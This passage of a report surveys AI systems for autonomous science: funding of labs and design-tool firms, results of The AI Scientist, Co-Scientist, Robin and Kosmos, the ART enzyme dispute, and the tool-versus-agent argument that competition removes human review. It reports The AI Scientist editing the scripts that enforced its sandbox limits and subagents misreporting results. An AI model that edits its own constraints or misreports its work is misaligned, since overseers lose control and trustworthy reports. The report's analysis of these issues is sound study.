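Nvidia, whose investment arm has backed Lila, Periodic and Radical AI, is an unusual investor because it also sells the chips these companies use. Bloomberg describes the Lilly project as part of an effort to create new markets for Nvidia's products, since Nvidia gets much of its revenue from a few technology companies. An investment that creates a customer can pay off for Nvidia even if the laboratory discovers little, so it is weaker evidence of confidence in the science than a pension fund's investment would be.

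Flagship's position is awkward because it invested heavily in an earlier generation of AI drug discovery, and Lila claims that autonomous laboratories can do what those methods could not. Lila calls the two approaches complementary, an explanation that Axios' *Pro Rata* found "not entirely convincing".

Private data may also lose some value if others pay for open data. In October 2026, Biohub, a non-profit research organisation, joined with Meta, Google DeepMind and the US government in a $1.8 billion effort to produce open biology data for AI. *Meta, Google DeepMind and the US back Biohub’s $1.8bn AI biology push* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Biohub's Alex Rives as saying that commercial participants need "some incentive". The effort threatens private biology laboratories more than materials laboratories, and open data won't cover every experiment a company might want. Still, a company that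 relies on exclusive data has to keep producing results that public projects don't.

### Public programmes

The US government's main programme, the Genesis Mission, supports AI for science through the national laboratories and private partners. In October 2026, officials announced its second phase of awards. Nvidia says it is working on several of the winning projects, which cover quantum computing, fusion, accelerator design and microelectronics. Much of the work in these fields involves design tools and simulations, so not all of the awards count as spending on autonomous laboratories.

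At the same event, Nvidia announced its own commitments, "valued at $1 billion" over five years, to university research, quantum computing and support for cloud companies that serve the government. The wording would allow Nvidia to provide computing time or equipment instead of cash, and none of the three areas is specific to agents.

The British government funds both discovery agents and companies that design molecules or materials. Its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, chose twelve "AI Scientist" projects and gave each about £500,000 for nine months' work, or only about £6 million in total. Its Sovereign AI fund joined a $2.1 billion funding round for the drug-design company Isomorphic Labs (Buntz, 2026, *Alphabet-spinoff Isomorphic Labs raises $2.1 billion in quest to ‘solve all disease’*) and a $450 million round for CuspAI, a materials company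 in Cambridge (Sovereign AI, 2026). Private investors led both rounds, so the totals are a poor guide to how much the government spent.

The Dutch public investor Invest-NL also joined the CuspAI round. Lila Sciences' *Announcing Lila’s $350M Series A and Incredible Partners on Our Mission* (2025) lists shareholders that include Michigan's public pension system, a subsidiary of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund, and IQT, which invests in technology for the US intelligence agencies. Pension funds buy shares for the return, so the Michigan system's stake is an ordinary investment rather than a decision about science policy.

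### The money going to design tools

Autonomous laboratories could attract more money every year while their share of investment in scientific AI falls. Companies that build proposal tools are the obvious comparison. Their models predict how molecules or materials behave and suggest new ones.

The largest of these companies is Isomorphic, which Google's parent company, Alphabet, created to build on AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. It raised $600 million in March 2025, $2.1 billion in May 2026 and $5 billion in November. The November round was the biggest private round in biotechnology's history, according to BioSpace's *Isomorphic Labs breaks biotech VC fundraising record with $5B series C*. Isomorphic declined to give its valuation, but Bloomberg had reported about $50 billion, according to NDTV's *Alphabet's Isomorphic Labs Raises $5 Billion In Sequoia-Led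 Funding Round*.

Chai Discovery designs antibodies and other molecules. In December 2025 it raised $130 million at a valuation of $1.3 billion, with the stated aim of building a "computer-aided design suite", according to SVDaily's *Chai Discovery Raises $130 Million* (2026). In 2026 it raised another $400 million at a valuation of $3.8 billion. Chai Discovery says its software gives scientists at drug companies access to its models, which makes the software a tool for proposing molecules.

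CuspAI raised $100 million in September 2025 and $450 million in July 2026, the second round at a valuation of $2.6 billion, according to Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises Kleiner Perkins and NEA on CuspAI's US$450 Million Series B* (2026). Earendil Labs, which uses AI to develop antibody drugs, raised $787 million in March 2026. BioSpace's *Backed by Sanofi, Pfizer, Earendil Bags $787M for AI-Driven Biologics Design* also mentions Generate:Biomedicines' $425 million stock-market listing that month.

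The completed private rounds, including Chai's $70 million Series A and Edison's seed round, add up as follows.

| Group | 2025 | 2026, to November |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous laboratories and discovery agents | $1.1B | $1.3B |
| Prediction and design companies | $0.9B | $8.7B |
| Prediction and design companies without Isomorphic | $0.3B | $1.6B |

In 2025 the design companies raised about as much as the laboratory and agent companies. In 2026 they raised nearly seven times as much as that group, mainly because of Isomorphic. Even without Isomorphic, the design companies' total grew about fivefold, while the total for laboratory and agent companies rose by less than a fifth. Nearly all of the laboratory and agent money in 2026 went to Discovery Loop, which is starting with software. If Lila's $2 billion deal went through, the laboratory and agent total for the year would be $3.3 billion,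 compared with $8.7 billion for the design companies.

These sums cover a dozen companies, and the classification of one company, Project Prometheus, could change the comparison. Jeff Bezos helps to run the company, which is developing AI for engineering and manufacturing. Press reports in November 2025 put its initial funding at $6.2 billion, but it had said very little about how autonomous its systems would be. Counting it as an agent company would put agents far ahead in 2025.

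Drug developers also have expenses that materials laboratories do not. Isomorphic, for example, plans to use part of its $5 billion to take its own drugs towards clinical trials. Investors in a large round for a drug company are therefore partly funding its drugs, so a preference for design tools does not explain all of the funding gap.

Many investors have backed both approaches. Andreessen Horowitz led Periodic's seed round and later joined Isomorphic's Series C. General Catalyst has invested in Lila and Chai, and Kleiner Perkins has invested in Chai, CuspAI and Discovery Loop. Alphabet, which owns much of Isomorphic, has also invested in Discovery Loop. A fund that invests in both kinds of company expects at least one of them to do well and needn't believe that agents will replace design tools.

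Investors give different reasons for backing model companies and laboratory companies. Several of Chai's backers pointed to drug companies that already use its models, according to Fierce Biotech's *Chai brews up $400M series C to fuel AI molecule models*. A partner at Sequoia, which co-led Isomorphic's latest round, said the company had found scaling laws, meaning its models improve predictably with more computing power and data. The case for the laboratory companies depends more on data they have yet to collect.

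### What a valuation can prove

Investors who put up their own money have a reason to think carefully, so a high valuation is evidence of what they expect. But it depends on both the chance of success and the size of the payoff, so it doesn't show by itself whether they think the system will probably work. Ignoring the time investors have to wait, a valuation of $8.5 billion fits a 50% chance that a company will one day be worth $17 billion and a 50% chance that it will be worth nothing. It fits a 10% chance of $85 billion and a 90% chance of nothing equally well.

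A large funding round also doesn't show that a company's system already works. Isomorphic has raised at least $7.7 billion without disclosing a drug in clinical trials. Discovery Loop reports more than 5,000 automated cycles in which agents worked on its models and infrastructure, according to UA.News' *Startup co-founded by Google’s former chief scientist raises $1.2 billion*. That count measures activity, and Inc. Russia notes that nobody has shown that Discovery Loop's system can develop stronger AI models entirely on its own.

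Discovered Materials, a small startup, let agents built on leading AI models work for several days on each of five open problems in materials science, with internet access and other resources. The agents made little headway, according to Fernholz's *A YC startup is putting $1M behind 5 unsolved materials science problems*. The company then offered $1 million in prizes for solutions. Its co-founder Advaith Sridhar said problems in this field are harder to state clearly than those in mathematics, where an answer is either right or wrong. That difficulty affects pipelines as well as agents, because both need a way to recognise success. The test was informal, and companies like Periodic would object that the agents needed a laboratory.

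Some companies have turned to products they can sell sooner. Kahn (2026) reports in *Orbital Industries, startup using AI to discover exotic new materials* that Orbital Materials, which set out to find new materials with AI, changed its name to Orbital Industries and raised $50 million with a focus on two products for data centres. This looks like a narrower aim, although any materials company eventually has to choose particular products.

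The laboratory companies have also begun to sell their technology as a service. Lila opened its platform to a first group of paying customers in October 2025 and can also license what it discovers, according to Contrary Research. Periodic is working with chipmakers on heat dissipation and training agents to speed up research and engineering tasks. Neither company has given up its larger goal, but customers who pay for help with a problem will often want to decide what to test, so these contracts could leave the agents with less control over the search than the founders have promised investors.

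## What systems that carry out whole studies have delivered

Investors in autonomous laboratories are mostly paying for future results. A few research systems already have a record, which shows fairly clearly how the work was divided between the systems and people. Four of the best known are The AI Scientist, Co-Scientist, Robin and Kosmos.

The systems did not move steadily from proposing research to carrying it out. The AI Scientist, the earliest of the four, carried out every step of a study because its subject was machine learning and its experiments were programs. Half a year later, Co-Scientist only proposed hypotheses in biomedicine. Robin then both proposed hypotheses and interpreted the results of laboratory experiments, and Kosmos ran long analyses of data that scientists had already collected.

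### The AI Scientist and blind review

Researchers at Sakana AI, the University of Oxford and the University of British Columbia built The AI Scientist to do machine-learning research from start to finish. The system comes up with an idea, writes code to test it, runs the experiments, plots the results and writes a paper with a literature review. A language model then reviews the paper using a machine-learning conference's guidelines. *The AI Scientist* (2024) puts the cost at about $15 per paper.

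The experiments ran in a sandbox with a fixed time limit on each run. The developers let the system edit its experiment code, but it also edited the scripts that ran the experiments. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) treats this as a case of a system breaking out of its constraints. The system had little access to anything outside the sandbox, so its edits had little effect there.

A 2025 successor, AI Scientist-v2, no longer needed code templates and explored possible experiments as a branching tree. Its developers submitted three of its manuscripts for blind review at a workshop of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the developers withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. The company Intology reported a similar success for its Zochi system at the main ACL conference on language processing, although people helped prepare that manuscript and answer the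 reviewers.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, explain why such acceptances are weak evidence. NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, twice gave the same submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have failed on a second try. Automated papers are also cheap, so a developer can submit many and report only the successes. If each paper has a chance p of acceptance, the chance that reviewers accept at least one of n papers is

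P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each paper has a 20% chance of acceptance, submitting three gives a 49% chance of at least one acceptance, and submitting twenty gives 99%. Twenty papers would cost $300 at the 2024 system's price. The workshop test is more informative than most because the system's developers disclosed that they submitted three papers. Still, one acceptance in three at a workshop shows only that the system can sometimes write a passable small paper.

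### From hypotheses to laboratory results

Co-Scientist, which Google built on its Gemini models, starts from a scientist's objective and the existing evidence. Its agents propose hypotheses and compare them in a tournament, and the system develops the better ones further. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025) reports that the hypotheses kept improving in automated evaluations as the system used more computing power. Neither the tournament nor these evaluations can establish that a hypothesis is true, so the important evidence comes from experiments.

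In Google's best-known test, Co-Scientist suggested existing drugs and drug combinations that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Laboratory tests outside the body confirmed some of the suggestions. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) lists two further areas of validation, new drug targets and how microbes resist drugs.

A successful laboratory test makes a hypothesis worth pursuing, but a drug that works in a dish can fail in patients. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) warns that people can mistake an experiment-ready hypothesis for a broader discovery.

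FutureHouse's Robin proposes a hypothesis and an experiment, then interprets the results and revises the hypothesis. Two of its agents, Crow and Falcon, search the literature, and a third, Finch, analyses data.

Ghareeb and Chang (2025) applied their system, Robin, to dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. The disease affects a layer of cells that supports the retina, partly by clearing away its worn-out material. Robin proposed strengthening this clearing process and identified a drug, ripasudil, that might do so. It produced all the hypotheses, experimental plans, data analyses and data figures in the main text of the paper. Its agents search papers and analyse data, so they could not do the laboratory work.

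Ghareeb and Chang call ripasudil both "a novel treatment" and "a promising therapeutic candidate". Laboratory evidence so far supports only the second description. Their description of Robin's approach as semi-autonomous is accurate, because the system made most of the intellectual decisions but people took every measurement.

### Kosmos and its error rate

Kosmos comes from Edison Scientific, a FutureHouse spin-off. A scientist gives Kosmos an objective and a dataset, and it works for up to 12 hours. In each cycle it starts up to ten tasks, some for agents that search the literature and others for agents that write and run analysis code. It adds summaries of the results to a shared record, called a world model, and uses that record to choose the next tasks. At the end it writes three or four reports in which every statement links to a paper or to the code behind it.

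The shared record is there because earlier agents lost coherence after a limited number of actions. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) report that in an average run, Kosmos reads 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code, nearly ten times as much code as Robin wrote.

To measure accuracy, Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports that they considered representative. Scientists tried to confirm each statement with their own analysis or literature search, without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages and the total.

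| Basis of the statement | Confirmed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis of the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All statements | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

Kosmos is least reliable on synthesis, where most of the scientific interpretation happens. If a synthesis statement needed one correct data result and one correct literature result, and errors in the two were independent, both would be right about 70% of the time (0.855 × 0.821). Only 58% of the synthesis statements were correct, which suggests that Kosmos also makes mistakes when it combines correct results. This is tentative, because there were only 19 statements and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 77%.

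An average report in the sample had 34 statements to check, of which about seven were wrong. A reader who doesn't know which seven has to check all 34 or risk relying on a wrong one. The links to code and papers make checking easier.

Mitchener and colleagues estimate that a Kosmos run does about four months of an expert's work. They allow 15 minutes for each paper and two hours for each of 166 data analyses, which comes to 707 hours, or 4.1 months at 174 hours a month. This is the time a person would need to repeat everything Kosmos did, although a good scientist might skip most of those papers. Seven academic groups that worked with Kosmos instead estimated how long its findings would have taken them, and their estimates averaged 6.1 months, with a standard deviation of 2.5. The time needed to reach the findings is a better measure, but the groups were guessing about work they never did.

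Mitchener and colleagues describe seven discoveries by Kosmos. Three reproduce findings from manuscripts it had not read, and four make new contributions. One of the reproductions used brain measurements from 17 mice in an experiment on cooling, which protects the brain from injury. Kosmos concluded, as the original researchers had, that the cooled brains were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA. This shared interpretation is more impressive than the nearly exact match between their estimates of the chemical changes, because both analyses used the same measurements and were likely to match closely if Kosmos made no errors.

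Kosmos also tried to rule out the possibility that the cells were making these molecules from scratch. It couldn't do so conclusively, because that would have required measurements over time and the data recorded amounts at only one moment. A scientist with a laboratory could have taken those measurements, but Kosmos had to work with the data it was given.

### Which steps people kept

| System | Who chose the question | Who designed the test | Who carried it out | Who judged the result |
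|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist | The system, within machine learning | The system | The system, in a sandbox | An automated reviewer, then workshop reviewers for v2 |
| Co-Scientist | A scientist set the objective, and the system proposed hypotheses | Scientists, with suggestions from the system | Laboratory scientists | Models ranked the hypotheses, and scientists judged the experiments |
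| Robin | People chose the disease, and the system chose the mechanism and the drug | The system | Laboratory staff | The system analysed the data, under expert oversight |
| Kosmos | A scientist, who also supplied the data | The system designed the analyses, but people had designed the original experiment | The system, on a computer | The system decided when to stop, and outside scientists checked its statements |

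*Quo Vadis?* (2026) describes The AI Scientist, Co-Scientist and Robin as retaining human expert oversight. In biology, people also did the physical work and chose the broad goal. Robots could take over some of the physical work, as they already have in closed-loop laboratories, but better equipment doesn't help with choosing a goal or judging whether a result matters. Kirgis and colleagues tested how well agents judge their own work.

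### Two research questions, two rejections

Kirgis and colleagues ran the test described in AI as Normal Technology to find out whether agents could answer an open-ended question, as opposed to raising a score. They gave the agents the questions behind two unpublished AI papers, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The researchers who wrote the papers had spent months on those questions and submitted their work to NeurIPS. They graded the agents' versions as if reviewing them for a conference, a method Kirgis and colleagues call a *shadow evaluation*.

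One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resemble the data it was built to handle. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 with $3,000 of model use, a virtual machine, web access and processors for experiments. Kirgis and colleagues gave each agent five days, which they later extended to six. They also fixed a software bug during the runs and asked for a rewrite because the first drafts were unreadable.

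The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired their computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. The original authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

The authors nevertheless gave the persona paper a 2 and the table paper a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. They criticised the choice of data, the reasoning, the lack of new contributions and the writing. Their main objections stem from how the agents handled early failures.

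Each agent started with its most ambitious hypothesis, tested it on a small or artificial dataset, and moved to a less ambitious one when the test failed. This is a bad way to search, because a small test can easily miss a real effect. A test that detects real effects only 30% of the time will reject seven out of ten good ideas.

The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The table agent tried and rejected six approaches within 14 hours. With more than 100 hours left, it decided to argue that no such detector could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the resulting paper, called the step from a few failed signals to this general claim "a huge leap".

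The agents could send drafts to other AI systems for review, and in fifteen rounds their own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The AI reviews included many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither looked for a different approach. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside reviewing tools.

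An accurate AI reviewer would be valuable because developers could use its verdicts to train better research agents. Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether their reviewer was accurate, because both papers it reviewed were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. To check whether the software around the model was the cause, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the table question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. This agent used up its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. Finding a real-world dataset was an improvement, but its experiments were again too small and its paper made no new contribution.

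The agents dropped marketable claims when the evidence went against them, supplied code to reproduce their results, and didn't hide failures to make their papers look better. Subagents misreported their results in five cases, and the main agent caught the error each time.

The study covered only two questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. The researchers acknowledge that some of the project's leaders were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. They couldn't test Anthropic's stronger Fable 5 model because Anthropic had deliberately limited it on this kind of research, and developers have since released much better models than the two they used. The rejections look sound, because hand-picked data and unsupported generalisations are faults whichever method a reviewer prefers. It is unclear how often today's best agents would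 fail in the same way.

### What the benchmarks leave out

Most benchmarks for research agents do not test the ability to carry out a whole study. RE-Bench sets seven research-engineering problems, MLE-Bench uses 75 data-science competitions, and CORE-Bench asks agents to reproduce published studies from their code and data. A program scores the answers in all three, which makes the tests easy to repeat but means the agent does not have to decide what would count as a good answer.

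A few tests are more open-ended. MLR-Bench takes 201 topics from conference workshops and grades whole papers, but language models do the grading. Volunteer PhD researchers assessed the reports written by a system called Agent Laboratory. Kirgis and colleagues mention a 2026 project in which experts compared agents' natural science papers with published originals.

Agents also use time poorly in some automatically scored tests. On PostTrainBench, where agents improve small language models within a time limit, people had to tell GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped early. A fixed search doesn't stop early, because its designers decide in advance how long it runs.

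### The enzyme dispute

In September 2026, Anthropic claimed that agents free to decide what was interesting had discovered a new enzyme system. According to *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), Claude found it "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The system has repeats like those of CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes.

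Anthropic's scientists asked Claude to look for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues describe a survey of 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours. According to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus*, the agents collected more than 200,000 possible reverse transcriptases and narrowed these to about 3,500 candidate systems, then to about 20.

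One agent examined the DNA beside an unusual enzyme gene in a virus that infects bacteria. It found a long series of repeats, compared them with known systems and wrote a report for the scientists. The scientists gave the name ART to the combination of enzyme, partner gene and repeats.

Anthropic's scientists then found that the repeats produce small RNA molecules, both in data from a 2022 infection experiment and in their own tests with *E. coli* bacteria. They haven't shown that the enzyme is active or that it uses these molecules, so ART's function is unknown. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* points out that a 2021 paper had already described such an enzyme and the stretch of DNA next to it in one virus. The new part was recognising the repeats and linking all three elements.

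Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said his group had been studying the same system for four years and that he had shared the work with Claude. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reported his doubts that the AI had made the discovery independently. He says he first found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNA molecules more than a year before the announcement, using the same 2022 infection data. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* reported that he had uploaded drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript on the enzymes to Claude.

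Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART. It also said that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team had no access to them.

Mestre doesn't claim to have proof that Anthropic took his work. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he says information about his research may have reached the model through training, but he thinks it more plausible that Anthropic's scientists gave the search more knowledge and direction than the word "autonomous" suggests.

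Dated drafts might prove that Mestre's group found ART first, but they can't show that Claude learned of it from the group, because researchers often reach the same result independently. Yoon and colleagues say that the agents' transcripts show Claude noticing the repeats while it examined the DNA, and that the team traced this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This is good evidence that Claude could spot the pattern itself, but it doesn't fully rule out that training influenced which enzymes the agents chose to examine. Outsiders would need Anthropic's training records to check.

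Mestre's second explanation also has some support. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, notes that four of the six people behind the preprint are senior molecular biologists. The lead author used to work in the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR. People made a valuable decision before the run began when they chose reverse transcriptases, which biotechnology already uses widely. The team's expertise doesn't prove that they guided the agents during the 21 hours.

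The dispute could discourage the use of such systems whichever explanation is right. Mestre is ending the projects he carried out with Claude, and Finkelstein expects many scientists to hesitate before giving these tools unpublished results. Agents that work on open questions need such material, while a score-only pipeline can often work from a problem statement and an evaluator.

### Autonomous science or faster assistance

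So far, there is better evidence that agents help scientists work faster than that they can do science autonomously. The agents worked alone for long stretches and directed the search themselves, but outside machine learning, people supplied the goals and the physical data. Agents did badly when they had to judge the quality of their own research, as in the test by Kirgis and colleagues.

These systems still do much more than make proposals. Nobody told the ART agents to look for repeats, and Kosmos chose hundreds of analyses on its own. Gustavo Sudre, a professor at King's College London, called Anthropic's open-ended instruction "a real shift" from asking a model to analyse a particular dataset. He added that most of the work is in turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge.

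Yoon and colleagues argue that ordinary genome searches miss anomalies because people define in advance what the software looks for. Agents could plausibly avoid this problem, but the ART search is a single success with no direct comparison against a well-designed search program. Anthropic also built its announcement around one of about 20 shortlisted systems. As with automated papers, one success is more informative when readers know what happened to the other attempts.

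The newest claims are in mathematics. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196* says that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge have proved the Riemann hypothesis. A computer can check a formal proof, so its correctness doesn't depend on reviewers' judgment, but a joint proof doesn't show how much the agent could have done alone.

Kirgis and colleagues accept that AI research could speed up greatly without agents that can answer open-ended questions, if most progress comes from work that can be clearly scored. In biology, by contrast, Yuval Elani of Imperial College London thinks robots are not close to doing the fiddly, one-off experiments that a good student does almost by instinct.

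## The argument that agents outcompete tools

In today's research systems, people still make many of the important decisions. According to an older argument from AI safety, competition will remove people from these decisions. The argument began in a dispute about whether developers of very capable AI would have to build agents.

### Karnofsky's tool and Gwern's reply

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, for assuming that such an AI would be an agent. He thought it could be a tool like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but leaves the driving to the user.

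Karnofsky wrote out the difference between a tool and an agent as two sets of instructions. Both begin by calculating which action would most increase some quantity, given the existing data. A tool then displays that action, its likely results and some alternatives, whereas an agent carries out the action. Programmers can usually separate the calculation from the execution, so he expected even very general AI to work as a tool by default. He also thought a tool would be much safer.

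One objection was that a tool would have to act to collect data. Karnofsky answered that his tool would take its data set D as fixed, perhaps with a few safe, preset ways of looking things up. If more data would help, it would display what to collect and why. People could later stop reviewing particular steps once those steps had proved reliable.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute responded in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). According to *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, he argued, among other points, that tool AI is far from trivial to build and that it is not obvious that developers should or will build general AI that way.

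In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen argues that agents have an economic advantage over tools, because users want things done and people slow the process down. He also argues that agents are more intelligent, because a system that chooses its own data and computations learns more from them.

### How a human step limits the pace

The economic half of the argument rests on Amdahl's law. If a step that takes a share p of the time becomes faster without limit, the whole cycle speeds up by at most a factor of 1/(1 − p), because the other steps still take as long as before. Gwern gives the example of an automated trading system in which a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision. Faster software can at most double the speed of that system. He also writes that eliminating a step that takes 10% of the time raises output by at most 10%. The exact limit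 is about 11%, since 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11.

The same improvements have very different effects on two invented cycles of ten hours each.

| | Software cycle | Laboratory cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Hours at the start | 8 machine + 2 human = 10 | 8 experiment + 1 model + 1 human = 10 |
| Machine or model 20 times faster | 0.4 + 2 = 2.4 hours, 4.2 times the speed | 8 + 0.05 + 1 = 9.05 hours, 1.10 times the speed |
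| Human step also replaced by one of 0.1 hours | 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 hours, 20 times the speed | 8 + 0.05 + 0.1 = 8.15 hours, 1.23 times the speed |

In the software cycle, the person's two hours go from 20% of the total time to 83% once the machine is faster. Replacing the person would make the cycle only 1.23 times as fast before the machine speeds up, but 4.8 times as fast afterward. Gwern concludes that as AI improves, it can be worthwhile to replace a person even with an AI that is worse in many other respects.

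Once the model is faster, replacing the person in the laboratory speeds up the work by only about 11%, because the experiment takes nearly all the time. If robots cut the experiment from eight hours to two, replacing the person would speed up the work by 42%. Companies that build faster laboratories therefore increase the pressure to remove people from them.

The calculation assumes that cycles run one after another. A laboratory can also run many in parallel, in which case the reviewers' total working time matters more than the delay in any one cycle. If each review takes two hours, a person working an eight-hour day can review four cycles a day, however fast the machines are.

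This half of the argument holds for proposal tools but barely applies to score-only pipelines, which have no person inside the loop. FunSearch went through about a million candidates without anyone approving each one. An agent could still save time outside the loop, where people write the evaluator beforehand and study the results between runs. Within the loop, an agent that runs ten test scripts before each submission may well be slower than a pipeline.

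### When human review became the bottleneck

Software companies provide the best evidence of what happens to a human step when the work before it speeds up. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output within a year by using AI. The officer measured output in merged *pull requests*. A pull request is a proposed set of code changes that colleagues can review, and merging it adds the changes to the main code.

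The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer was opening 2.09 times as many pull requests per month as in early 2025. The company's total volume had grown 3.1-fold, but the number of code reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold.

The company dealt with the difference mainly by letting more work skip human review. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. If these shares and the growth in volume are measured from the same months, people reviewed about 2.4 times as many pull requests as before, but about nine times as many received no human review.

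Human reviews also became less thorough. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Gwern had predicted something similar, using drone operators as his example. He expected that people who are supposed to control a system would start to approve whatever it produces when they have too much to review.

The company's software did not obviously get worse. The share of changes it merged and the share it later reversed both stayed roughly stable. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures miss outages and code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. The study therefore shows that a company under pressure will give up much of its human review, but it is weaker evidence on whether that was wise.

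The size of the productivity gain is also uncertain. He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier output, allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate is a gain of 1.46 times. However, developers chose when to start using AI, and the company placed no limit on their AI spending. The researchers regard their results as an upper bound for the industry.

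Review is also limited in open-source projects, where no manager has set a target. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without an explicit review. Contributors who didn't own the code got approval faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members. Reviewing AI-generated code may also take more time. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which such code went through 11.8% more rounds. He et al. found no increase in rounds, but AI-written pull requests at their company took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge.

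### How much of the speed reaches users

Faster coding matters less if the later stages of development can't keep up. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier.

Developers made about 40% more commits (small bundles of saved changes) with autocomplete. Agents that work alongside the developer brought the total increase to 140%, and agents that work alone brought it to 180%. The number of projects they worked on rose by only 50%, and the number of software releases by 30%.

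The contrast between 180% and 30% slightly overstates the loss. Autonomous agents can't publish a release, so Demirer and colleagues left them out of the 30%. Leaving them out of both figures gives 140% more commits and 30% more releases, which is still a large gap.

Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. If the earlier output grows by a factor A and human effort stays the same, the output of the next stage grows by a factor

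G = (θA^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ measures how strongly a stage depends on the earlier output, and σ, the *elasticity of substitution*, measures how easily that output can replace human effort. When σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes Amdahl's law, with θ as p. The best fit to the data is θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, a tighter bottleneck than Amdahl's. With θ at 0.75, unlimited output from one stage could at most quadruple the output of the next under Amdahl's law, but could increase it by at most 59% with the fitted σ.

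The losses build up over the five steps from lines of code to a release. With the fitted values, an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9%. Demirer and colleagues fitted the model to autocomplete alone and call it highly stylised, so this figure illustrates the mechanism and is not a forecast.

Autocomplete raised software releases by 10%, and agents that also help with the later steps of preparing commits and pull requests raised them by a further 20%. Demirer and colleagues think the bottleneck moves to later steps as tools take on more of the work. These results support Gwern's argument, since automating more of the steps brought larger gains.

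However, removing people from production can't remove every bottleneck. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but total use of new apps didn't rise. Many of these apps may be poor, or users may have no attention to spare. The same could happen in science if agents produced more papers than researchers had time to check.

Companies can also ease a bottleneck by adding people. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* reports Demirer's advice to make coding teams smaller and move resources to later stages, such as merging, releasing and maintaining software. More reviewers can handle more work, but each review still takes as long. Adding reviewers therefore suits a laboratory that runs many slow experiments in parallel better than a search that needs a decision every few seconds.

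### Why it helps to choose what to measure

Gwern considers the gain in intelligence more important than the economic one. His reasoning starts from the fact that some observations are much more informative than others.

Suppose a laboratory knows that a material melts somewhere between 0 and 1,024 °C and wants to find the melting point to within one degree. Testing every degree takes about a thousand measurements, while testing the middle of the remaining range and discarding half the range after each result takes ten. In general, this second method reduces the number of measurements needed to reach an error of ε from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε). Gwern cites a result of this form from *active learning*, in which a program picks the examples it learns from.

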